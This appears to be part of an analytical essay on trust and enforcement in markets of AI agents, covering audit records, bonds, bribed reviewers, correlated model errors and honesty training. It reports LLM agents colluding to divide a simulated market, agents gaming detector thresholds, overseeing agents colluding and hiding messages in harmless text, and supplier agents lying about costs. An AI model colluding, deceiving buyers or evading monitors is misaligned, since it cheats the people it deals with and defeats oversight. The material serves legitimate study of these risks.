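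More detailed records reduce what agents can lie about. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, describes compact records for AI systems in medicine and finance. Each record covers one run of a system and identifies the code, the model version, the data and the state of the machine. Like attestation, such a record could show which model the supplier used, but not whether the translation was good. Kao is concerned that a future quantum computer could break the signatures on these records, so evidence that has to last for decades needs newer kinds of signature.

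A false log entry can still help the buyer, because the supplier cannot later deny having made the claim. Suppose the log claims 70 units of work, but the company that rents out the model billed the supplier for only 10. Comparing the two records can expose the lie, because the companies kept them separately and the model company gains nothing from the lie. Catching the supplier would be much harder with only its own log, however well protected.

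Evidence is weaker when several agents share the work. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) gives an example in which one agent delegates a task, another selects a service, and the network arranges the resources. Logs of the network traffic show which machines exchanged data, but they aren't enough to establish who is responsible. The record must also contain what each agent asked for and what authority it had at the time, since authority can expire halfway through a task.

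### Written rules and enforced rules in a simulated market

A simpler alternative is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and leave out the penalty. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents that could profit from dividing a market between them.

The setting is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms make the same two products, and each has lower costs than the other for one of them. The firms can't talk to each other. They can compete in both products, or each can leave one product to the other and charge more for the one it keeps.

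Figures from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which the experiment set out to replicate, show how tempting it is for the firms to divide the market. The price of each product is 100 minus half of total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50. If the firms compete, the price settles at about 63 and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each keeps to its cheaper product and produces the amount that maximises its profit, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round.

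Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In another, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, an automatic detector watched the public figures for signs of market division, and a separate program imposed penalties:

- A first finding brought a public warning, with no cost.
- Further findings brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
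- As a last resort, the program shut the firm out of the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
- Firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

The paper states the same deterrence condition as above, with the profit from collusion in place of the 60. With Lin's figures, a fine of 35% of 1,800, or 630, would remove the gain from dividing the market if it were imposed at least 56% of the time.

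The experiment pitted GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and each other, with 90 runs in each condition. The score measures how far the firms specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
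| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. It lowered Grok's score from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings.

That is a large effect, and it agrees with the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, in which contracts with automatic payments made selfish models cooperate. But the threat of a fine rarely made the agents follow the rules from the start. The program acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Much of the improvement may have come from agents that changed their behavior after a penalty, which does less to help buyers who had already been cheated.

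The experiment also favoured enforcement in ways that a real market might not. The detector watched for specialisation and concentration, which the score also measures, so both could have missed a firm that colluded in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They had also tuned the penalties in the same market before the final runs. The agents under enforcement received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

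As in the contract experiments, software could observe every move. A reviewer of translations has to read Finnish.

### What a caught cheat would pay for silence

Now suppose the reviewer can be bribed. A supplier caught by the reviewer stands to lose its bond of 240, so it would pay up to 240 to keep the finding quiet. If exposure would also cost it future trades worth 270, as in the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, it would pay up to 510. Either amount is far more than the reviewer's fee for the check, which may be 20.

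Raising the penalty therefore raises the bribe. If the two sides settle on half the bond, the supplier pays 120 when caught, which costs it 0.25 × 120 = 30 on average, and cheating is profitable again. A bond of 480 would restore the deterrent because the bribe would also double, although the buyer would receive none of that money. Even the larger bond would not deter cheating at all if the supplier's operator secretly owned the reviewer, because the bribe would stay within the company.

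A corrupt reviewer can also demand money from a supplier that did good work, threatening to report the work as junk if the supplier refuses. If it extorts the same sum from every supplier, honest or not, the penalty no longer gives anyone a reason to be honest.

The marketplace could also take a bond from the reviewer, but it would have to be large. If one bribe in ten is detected, the reviewer must stand to lose at least 2,400 when caught taking a bribe of 240. Planting worthless translations among the work it checks would expose a lazy reviewer, but not a corrupt one that approves bad work only for suppliers who pay, unless the marketplace's decoy supplier also offers a bribe.

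Another approach is to give each conspirator a reason to report the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Idowu and colleagues that includes leniency for whistleblowers among anti-collusion measures. If the marketplace waives the penalty for whichever side confesses first, the supplier and the reviewer each risk being exposed by the other for as long as the secret lasts. A supplier that confesses should still have to repay the buyer's 100, or it could cheat, confess and keep the profit.

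### Several reviewers, random assignment and appeals

With three reviewers, a cheating supplier has more people to bribe. How much this helps depends on how many reviewers must agree before the supplier forfeits its bond. The figures below assume that each reviewer is as accurate as before and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | Cheats caught | Honest suppliers condemned | Bond needed | Honest supplier's average loss |
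|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 25% | 2% | 261 | 5.2 |
| Any one of three | 58% | 5.9% | 116 | 6.8 |
| At least two of three | 16% | 0.1% | 387 | 0.5 |

Under the "any one" rule, a supplier that cheats has to bribe every reviewer that caught it, and each of them can demand the whole bond. But a single corrupt reviewer can blackmail an honest supplier. Requiring two reviewers to agree protects honest suppliers much better, but it requires a larger bond and makes a cover-up cheaper, because if exactly two reviewers caught the cheat, it needs to bribe only one.

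The assumption that reviewers err independently matters a lot. Three copies of one language model will tend to miss the same errors, so the second and third reviews add little information. Reviewers can also collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier work warning that even overseeing agents can collude, and that agents can hide messages inside harmless-looking text.

Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a bribe in advance. Suppose 4 of a marketplace's 20 reviewers are corrupt. If the marketplace picks one at random after delivery, the supplier has a 20% chance of getting a corrupt one. If it picks three and follows the majority, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 9%. These odds hold only if the 20 reviewers are 20 separate parties. In a Sybil attack, someone who controls the four corrupt reviewers could register another 20 under invented names and would then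 control 24 out of 40.

Allowing appeals to a slower and more careful reviewer corrects mistakes and weakens blackmail, because a threat to file a false report has less force when the supplier can get the report overturned. Suppose every supplier found guilty appeals, and the reviewer clears 90% of the honest ones and 5% of the cheats. The false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, while the chance of catching a cheat falls only from 25% to about 24%. The bond drops slightly, to 255, and an honest supplier's average loss falls from about 5 to 0.5, not counting the cost of the appeals.

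Buyers also need a right of appeal, because a bribed reviewer reports nothing. The supplier then has no verdict to contest, so only the buyer has a reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Reversing a payment

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to refund the buyer. At a 2026 conference reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A buyer whose agent pays another way can't count on the same protection. Rinearson welcomed the industry's work on evidence about agents' actions but thought trust would need regulation in the long term.

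A refund by itself is a weak deterrent, because a supplier that has to return the 100 loses only the 10 it spent on junk. Like a bond of 100, refunds remove the gain from cheating only if at least 60% of cheated buyers get them. Easy refunds also tempt the buyer to reject good work, as escrow does.

Whether penalties work depends largely on whether buyers find it worthwhile to complain. Suppose a dispute costs the buyer 90 and it has an 80% chance of recovering its 100. It would spend 90 to gain an average of 80, so it doesn't complain, and a supplier that keeps its frauds small never faces a penalty. If the loser pays the costs, complaining is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 90 = 62. That rule works only when the supplier can pay, which is another reason to collect a deposit beforehand.

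A valid signature doesn't settle a dispute in which the buyer's operator says it never wanted the purchase. Biometric Update notes that the law of delegation was written with human representatives in mind. It isn't obvious how that law applies when an agent stayed within its permissions but misunderstood its instructions.

A bank can return a payment, but some consequences can't be reversed, such as a competitor seeing a confidential document. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, like executing a trade or deleting a database, than for drafting an email. A buyer agent, for example, might have to stop and get its operator to accept responsibility before sending the document.

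### Who pays when the agent can't

An agent with no money of its own can't compensate anyone, so any compensation has to come from someone else. The executives interviewed in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* mostly hold the organisation that uses the agent responsible. Jerry Caviston, who heads the software company Archive360, accepts that a model's provider may share responsibility for a defect, but argues that a company can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. These are business people's opinions, and a court may divide the blame differently.

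There is a good economic argument for penalizing an agent's operator. The operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and can switch the agent off, so the penalty falls on someone who can prevent the next fraud. The same reasoning applies to a chain of agents. If a supplier passes a job to a sub-agent that returns junk, the supplier can refund the buyer and then try to recover the money from the sub-agent's operator. The buyer doesn't have to work out which agent failed, and the supplier has a reason to choose its sub-agents carefully.

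Operators can avoid paying penalties in full by holding few assets. Suppose a company sets up a subsidiary with 50 in the bank to run the supplier. A cheated buyer that wins its case recovers at most 50 of the 100 it lost, and the subsidiary closes. The buyer bears the rest of the loss unless a rule or contract makes someone else liable.

A marketplace can take over that loss by guaranteeing refunds. If 5% of trades end in a refund of 100 that it can't recover, the guarantee costs it an average of 5 per trade, which gives it a direct interest in demanding bonds and expelling bad suppliers. In open settings there may be no marketplace to do this. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach, and that no existing actor is responsible for some risks.

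An insurer could guarantee the bond for an honest supplier that can't afford it. Guaranteeing a bond of 261 would cost the insurer about 5 per deal for an honest supplier and 65 for a cheat, so the insurer has to tell them apart, as the buyer did at the start. It has some advantages over the buyer, since it sees many deals and can refuse cover to a supplier that won't open its logs. But it must also make the supplier pay something after a fraud, through a higher premium or a claim on its later earnings. If the insurer bears the full 261 itself, the supplier keeps its extra 60 and the bond doesn't deter fraud.

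A bond large enough to deter cheating may still be too small to compensate the victim. The bond of 240 is based on what the supplier gains by cheating, not on what the buyer might lose. If the buyer signs a contract because of a mistranslated clause and loses 5,000, the forfeited bond covers less than a twentieth of the loss. For a document like that, the buyer would do better to pay a second translator to read the text before anyone signs.

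## What remains when an agent is incompetent, or honest only under enforcement?

A bond gives a supplier a reason to do good work, but it doesn't make the supplier more competent. Suppose the supplier from the earlier example, which wrongly believes it can translate legal Finnish, gets 60% of such jobs right. However high the marketplace sets the bond, *p* stays at 60% and buyers lose 22 per job on average.

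Penalties still affect this supplier. With the bond of 261 and a reviewer who catches a quarter of bad translations and wrongly condemns 2% of good ones, the supplier forfeits about 29 per job on average, nearly all of its profit of 30. Its operator therefore has a reason to switch to a better model or stop offering Finnish legal translation, but learns this by delivering bad translations to real customers.

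### Ten steps in a row

Errors accumulate when a job has many steps. Suppose a contract passes through ten agents that extract the text, build a glossary, translate, check the figures and so on. Each does its own step correctly 95% of the time, and one error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Every agent is honest and seems dependable on its own, yet the buyer again loses 22 on average. With five steps, the chance that every step is done correctly is 77.4%, barely enough to make hiring worthwhile. For a ten-step job to be worth hiring for, each agent must be right at least 97.4% of the time.

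The same arithmetic also makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) asks how many steps *H* an agent can complete with a chance of success *s*, if it gets each step right with probability *p*. Solving *pᴴ* = *s* gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has at least an even chance of finishing 68 steps. At 99.5%, it has at least an even chance of finishing 138.

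The formula assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no correction, and real agents can do worse than it predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of different lengths. Based on one model's success on short tasks, the formula predicted a 33.0% success rate on tasks about four times as long, but the model achieved 22.2%.

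The ten models together averaged a 76.3% success rate on short tasks. By the formula, that would imply about 34% on the long ones, but they achieved 50.5%, and 52.1% on the longest. An average of strong and weak models isn't a clean test of the formula, but these results don't suggest that every agent's success declines at a fixed rate as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law. It describes runs that tend either to go well or to fail completely, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

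Recovering from errors may matter more than avoiding them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. A contaminated run can recover or fail for good, and long-term survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. If a check after each step of the translation job catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of success rises to 90%, and the buyer gains about 18 before paying for the checks. The agent that did the step should not be the one to check it, because agents rarely caught their own errors in a study of 2,518 recorded runs cited in the same paper.

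### Voting, and the errors that agents share

The buyer could instead give each step to three agents and accept the majority's answer. If each agent is right 95% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

Voting at every step would raise the chance of completing all ten from 60% to 93%. It works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a clause allows early termination. It is harder to use for translation, because two good translations of a page rarely match word for word. It also triples the work, so three full translations at 70 each would cost 210, for a text worth 130.

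Agents that run on the same model don't err independently. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. In their basic model, each agent's judgment combines an influence common to all the agents and one of its own, and the correlation is 0 if nothing is shared and 1 if everything is. Repeated runs of a single model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For open-weight models from different families, the mean was about 0.6.

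Applying their formula to agents that are each right 95% of the time gives these results:

| Errors of the three agents | Majority is right | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.3% | 93% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 96.9% | 73% |
| Identical | 95% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the buyer still shouldn't hire the agents, even if three of them vote on every step. Adding voters helps only up to a point. In this model, a committee of unlimited size would be wrong 1.7% of the time, more than twice as often as a committee of three independent agents.

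This limit comes from cases that mislead most voters at once. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in a very large committee, the majority's error rate equals the share of cases on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared influence only adds noise and never makes the typical voter worse than a coin toss, a large enough committee still gets the answer right.

Many legal questions seem to be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

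Hiring agents from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either, because their models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

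Combining different models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose models that fail on different questions. They compress two models' answers separately and then together. If the combined file is hardly larger than one of the separate files, the answers share many patterns. After adjusting for how often each character appears, they compared this measure with how often 38 models failed together on other tasks. Their index of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for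 the most different. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared failure, since the index was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale. A buyer could use the compression test to avoid near-duplicates, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

### Checking the work and choosing the worker

Shared errors also weaken review, because a model grading another's answer will accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the reviewer and the supplier run on related models, the reviewer may approve work only because both misunderstand a Finnish legal term in the same way.

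Reviewers do better when they can compare the work with something reliable. In an example in *JuryProbe* (2026), three judges all accepted a false claim that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games. When they were given a trusted text with the correct figure of 211, all three rejected the claim. A buyer looking for disagreement among the judges wouldn't have found the error. A marketplace should therefore give its reviewers the original contract, an agreed glossary and a list of the contract's figures. Reviewers asked only whether the Finnish reads well would miss a deadline that has changed from 13 days to 30.

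Agreement between different models is still useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models was unanimous but wrong on six of 198 science questions, and the study counted four of these as real errors. All four came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an enthalpy (a measure of heat) per mole. A buyer could accept unanimous answers on routine clauses and pay for a human opinion on terms that models are known to confuse.

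It is often cheaper to give an agent only the work it does well. Suppose a supplier gets 95% of business letters and 60% of legal contracts right in tests. On average, the buyer gains 23.5 from each letter and loses 22 on each contract, so it should send the letters to this supplier and the contracts elsewhere. The test jobs should also be as long as the real ones. Of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, but its performance dropped steeply on long ones.

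### Four beliefs behind a delegated task

Ability is only one of the things a buyer relies on when it hands over a job. Ramchurn and colleagues summarise work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, who analysed trust in terms of what one agent believes about another's mind. Before delegating, the buyer needs to believe four things about the supplier:

- **Competence**: it can do the task.
- **Willingness**: it has decided to do what it has proposed, and intends to do it.
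- **Persistence**: its intention is stable enough to last until the task is done.
- **Motivation**: it has some reason to help the buyer, and this reason will probably outweigh any reason to do otherwise.

The methods from the earlier sections support some of these beliefs much better than others.

| Belief | Screening | Incentives | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Good evidence, if the tests resemble the job | Add no skill, but may drive out weak suppliers | Good evidence once enough results are in |
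| Willingness | Weak evidence, because a cheat can behave well during tests | Strong support, if honest work pays more | Shows a lack of willingness only after work starts |
| Persistence | Attestation can show that the software is unchanged | Strong support, if stopping early costs money | Progress checks can reveal an abandoned job |
| Motivation | Very little evidence | Provide a reason for as long as they last | Adds a reason only if a penalty follows |

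The four beliefs also distinguish failures that look identical to the buyer. A supplier that doesn't know legal Finnish lacks competence. One that accepts the order while planning to send junk lacks willingness, and one that drops the work for a better-paid job lacks persistence. A larger bond could deter the last two but would not make the first supplier competent.

Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that relying on an agent can change the agent, for instance by making it more willing to serve. Ramchurn and colleagues object that this reasoning draws on human psychology. An agent built to pursue its operator's goals has no reason to respond that way unless it gains something.

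### Honest because the rules leave no choice

Incentives can make a supplier willing to do honest work, but they don't show how it would behave without them. Ramchurn and colleagues make this point, citing research on social exchange by Molm and others. If the rules prevent lying, an agent that interacts well earns no extra trust, because it might behave differently without those rules. It deserves more trust if it stays honest when the rules would let it lie.

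Suppose all suppliers are competent. Half always do honest work. When nothing forces them, the other half do honest work only half the time and send junk the rest of the time. A buyer that picks a supplier at random without protection has a *p* of 75% and loses 2.5 on average.

If a supplier then delivers five good translations without any enforcement, the chance that it belongs to the honest half rises from 50% to 97%, since only one in 32 of the others would manage five in a row. The next unprotected trade is worth about 28 to the buyer. If a perfect escrow service instead made both kinds of supplier deliver every time, the chance would stay at 50% no matter how many good translations the supplier delivered. A buyer that dropped the escrow because of this record would lose 2.5 on average.

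The enforced record shows that the supplier can translate legal Finnish, but it should count for much less as evidence of motive. When public registries carry reports from one marketplace to another, a score earned under escrow may mislead buyers in a market without escrow, unless each report states what protection the buyer had.

### Why Nissenbaum thinks security cannot produce trust

*Securing Trust Online* (Nissenbaum, 2001) makes a broader form of this argument. Nissenbaum thought many security experts and supporters of online commerce at the time misunderstood what trust is when they expected better security to make people trust the internet.

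Nissenbaum limits her argument to trust in people, organisations and other parties with intentions or motives, and calls reliance on computer systems "confidence". Trust in such parties normally depends on several things, including their past conduct, character and role, and whether the two sides share an interest. She trusts an airline pilot partly because he is on the same plane, but more because she knows about the training and accreditation pilots need. People also trust more readily in a society where betrayal becomes public and is punished, or where something like the limit on liability for credit card fraud protects those who trust the wrong person.

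The internet hides many of these clues, so people may not know who they are dealing with, what that person is like or which norms apply. Security experts proposed to fill the gap with access control, identification and surveillance. Nissenbaum argues that even if all three worked perfectly, they would not produce trust, for two opposite reasons.

One of Nissenbaum's arguments is that security goes too far. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm you and to expect that they won't. If a guarantee removes their power to harm you, you may be safe, but you are no longer trusting them. Her example is a violent psychopath in shackles, whom people nearby might feel safe from but would not trust. Her claim is partly about what the word "trust" means and partly about how trust develops. People learn to trust someone who had a chance to betray them and didn't take it, and perfect security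 removes that chance, as the escrow service did above. Nissenbaum also cites evidence that surveillance can weaken people's own motivation to behave well. Another drawback is that safety requires limits on what people may do online and with whom.

The other reason is that security doesn't go far enough. It concentrates on outsiders such as hackers, while much of the harm comes from insiders with every right to be there. Strangers killed only 22% of the victims in American murders where investigators knew the relationship between killer and victim. The insiders Nissenbaum has in mind online are mostly respectable companies that track visitors and collect personal data without permission, and firewalls don't keep them out. Trust also depends on motives. She cites Tom Tyler's finding that people's reactions to the police and courts depended more on the motives they attributed to officials than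 on whether their case went well.

Her point about insiders closely matches Ramchurn and colleagues' argument about admitted agents. A certificate keeps impostors away from the buyer, but it doesn't stop the supplier that returns junk, because that supplier is an insider.

### Does a buyer need more than dependable conduct?

The claim that security goes too far is less of a problem for agent markets, because the buyer wants a usable translation. If escrow and a good reviewer raise *p* to 99%, the buyer gains 28.7 on average, whether the supplier is decent or just afraid of losing its bond. Nissenbaum quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that trust is "merely an imperfect substitute for information". On that view, a buyer that can be certain of the result loses nothing of value by doing without trust.

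She accepts part of this. She thinks trust may not matter much when choosing a bank or a bakery, and that a highly secured internet would suit commerce and banking. She worries that constant scrutiny would discourage creative, political and unconventional activities, so she favours pockets of high security with only basic safety nets elsewhere. A market where agents buy translations could reasonably be one of those pockets. The evidence that surveillance weakens motivation is about people. It may apply to the staff who run a supplier, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same effect in a program that only maximises profit.

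Enforcement is a good substitute for trust only where someone can detect violations. If secretly selling the buyer's document makes a supplier no more likely to be accused, no bond can deter the sale. The buyer then has to withhold the document, find a supplier that can't send copies to anyone else, or rely on the supplier's motives. Motives therefore matter most when conduct is hard to check, which is also when the buyer has the least evidence about them.

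### Training agents to be honest

Developers could try to train the agent itself to be honest. They would place a model in situations where it could gain by lying, grade its replies, and adjust it to make honest replies more likely. For example, the model might play a supplier whose records list a job's cost as 70 and whose operator rewards it for a high price. When a buyer agent asks what the job costs, an honest supplier could answer 70 or decline to say, but it couldn't claim 95.

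Honesty is difficult to grade outside such constructed cases because it depends on what the agent believes. A grader that checks whether statements are true rewards accuracy rather than honesty. If the grader is another language model, the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured become part of the training. The grader would reward false statements that it also accepts as true and could punish true ones that it doesn't accept.

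The 2026 experiments by Tewolde and colleagues on contracts and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on collusion give some indirect evidence of how existing models behave when an operator's goal conflicts with good conduct. In both, models told to pursue their own gain behaved much better with enforcement than without it. Any good habits they had learned in ordinary training weren't strong enough to replace enforcement.

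Neither experiment measured honesty directly, because a player can defect, or a firm can leave a product to its rival, without saying anything false. Neither experiment trained a model to be honest and then tested it, so the results don't show what such training could achieve. Tang and colleagues did count false claims and impossible promises, but their models were answering users' requests and could not profit from lying.

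In long jobs, training has one advantage over written instructions: it doesn't depend on text that the agent may lose. *The Horizon Gap* warns that agents can lose the safety constraints they received at the start. When software condenses the record of a run to save space, it keeps what seems relevant to the task, so it may drop a constraint that hasn't come up yet. A supplier could lose the instruction "never misstate your costs" before it starts to negotiate. However, an operator with access to the model can sometimes undo the training with a small amount of fine-tuning.

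A direct test would have the same model negotiate with a buyer agent before and after honesty training. Its records would always show a cost of 70. Its operator would give no instruction about the price in some runs, ask for maximum profit in others, and tell it to claim the cost is 95 in the rest. There would be no reviewer or penalty, because honest answers under enforcement would be weak evidence that the training worked. The negotiations should also cover goods and lies that weren't in the training, to test whether the model had learned more than a list of forbidden answers.

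A good result would be evidence about that model only. The buyer would still need attestation to know that the supplier runs it, and an operator that wants a supplier to lie can choose a different model.
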